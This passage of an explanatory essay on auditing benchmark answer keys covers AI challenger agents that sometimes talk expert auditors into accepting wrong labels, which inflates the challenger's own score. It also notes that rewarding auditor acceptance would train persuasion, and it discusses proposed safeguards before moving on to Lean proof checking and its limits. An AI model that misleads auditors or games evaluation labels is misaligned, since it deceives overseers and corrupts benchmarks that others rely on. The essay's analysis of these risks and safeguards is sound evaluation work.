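The first audit gives some idea of how often this might happen. Huang and colleagues report that the agent misled the experts on 2.8% of the hidden claims, but the denominator includes all the claims on which the agent was right or the expert was already wrong. The expert had been right and the agent was wrong on 23 claims, and the experts switched to the wrong answer on four of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. The experts also switched on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the agent was right, so they were evidently judging the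 evidence rather than simply deferring to the agent.

Suppose a challenger disputes 100 of the 621 labels in the test set and is right about 60 of them. At those rates, the auditor would accept 48 of the correct challenges and about seven of the 40 wrong ones. The benchmark would improve, but the seven new errors would all match the challenger's mistakes. They would raise the challenger's score by 1.1 points and lower the score of a rival with the right answers by the same amount. If the challenger persuaded the auditor to accept half of its wrong challenges, both changes would be 3.2 points.

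The experiment may understate the danger, because nothing suggests that anyone had trained these agents to persuade auditors. A developer who rewarded a model whenever auditors accepted its challenges would be training it to do so. Earlier experiments also found that people accept more wrong answers when a model explains them.

Huang and colleagues' fact-checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on their benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best competing system, GPT-Researcher. Two of the three challengers that had shaped the labels were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which could have biased the labels in its favor. If each version had misled the experts on 2.8% of claims, and GPT-Researcher had been right about all of those, the 14.3-point lead would be overstated by about 11 points. Even in this unlikely case, DeepFact-Eval would stay ahead. No competitor beat it on the hidden claims either,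 where challengers couldn't change the answers.

The team keeps monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims, publishes a log of changes, and plans a new expert audit whenever updates have altered more than 5% of the verdicts. It also tested requiring both a human and an AI auditor to accept each change. With this rule, accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the rule also blocked some good corrections.

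In the first audit, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 16 hidden claims, and none of those labels improved. The team intends to leave most future audits to AI agents, and two similar models would probably share more errors than a model and a person do.

Scoring each challenger on a version of the benchmark that leaves out its own proposed changes would be a simple further protection. Its challenges could still correct the labels for everyone else, but it would gain nothing from winning a bad challenge. Auditors could also see the two arguments without knowing which came from the challenger.

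### Claims that a computer can check

Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a proof without consulting other sources. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify every step. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if many experts doubt it.

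Formal checking can also expose errors that human experts missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The work revealed many errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy.

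The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. An answer key that listed the theorem as true would have been correct all along, even though the published proof was faulty.

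A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

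Long definitions make this comparison harder. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The post calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

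An annotator should also check which result the Lean code proves. Xena counted 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary.

A formal proof of a theorem doesn't certify a written proof of it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, so an answer key can record the problem as solved. But answers about how the written argument works need a separate check.

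The program that checks proofs can also have faults, so the regress remains in a small way. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and anyone can recheck old proofs on the corrected version. Faults in the checker are a much easier problem than checking an encyclopedia, because one repair improves the check of every proof.

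Few of the facts in a typical answer key are purely mathematical. For the FACTS question about three Olympic boxers, a computer can confirm that their birth years add up to 5821, but somebody still has to find out when they were born.
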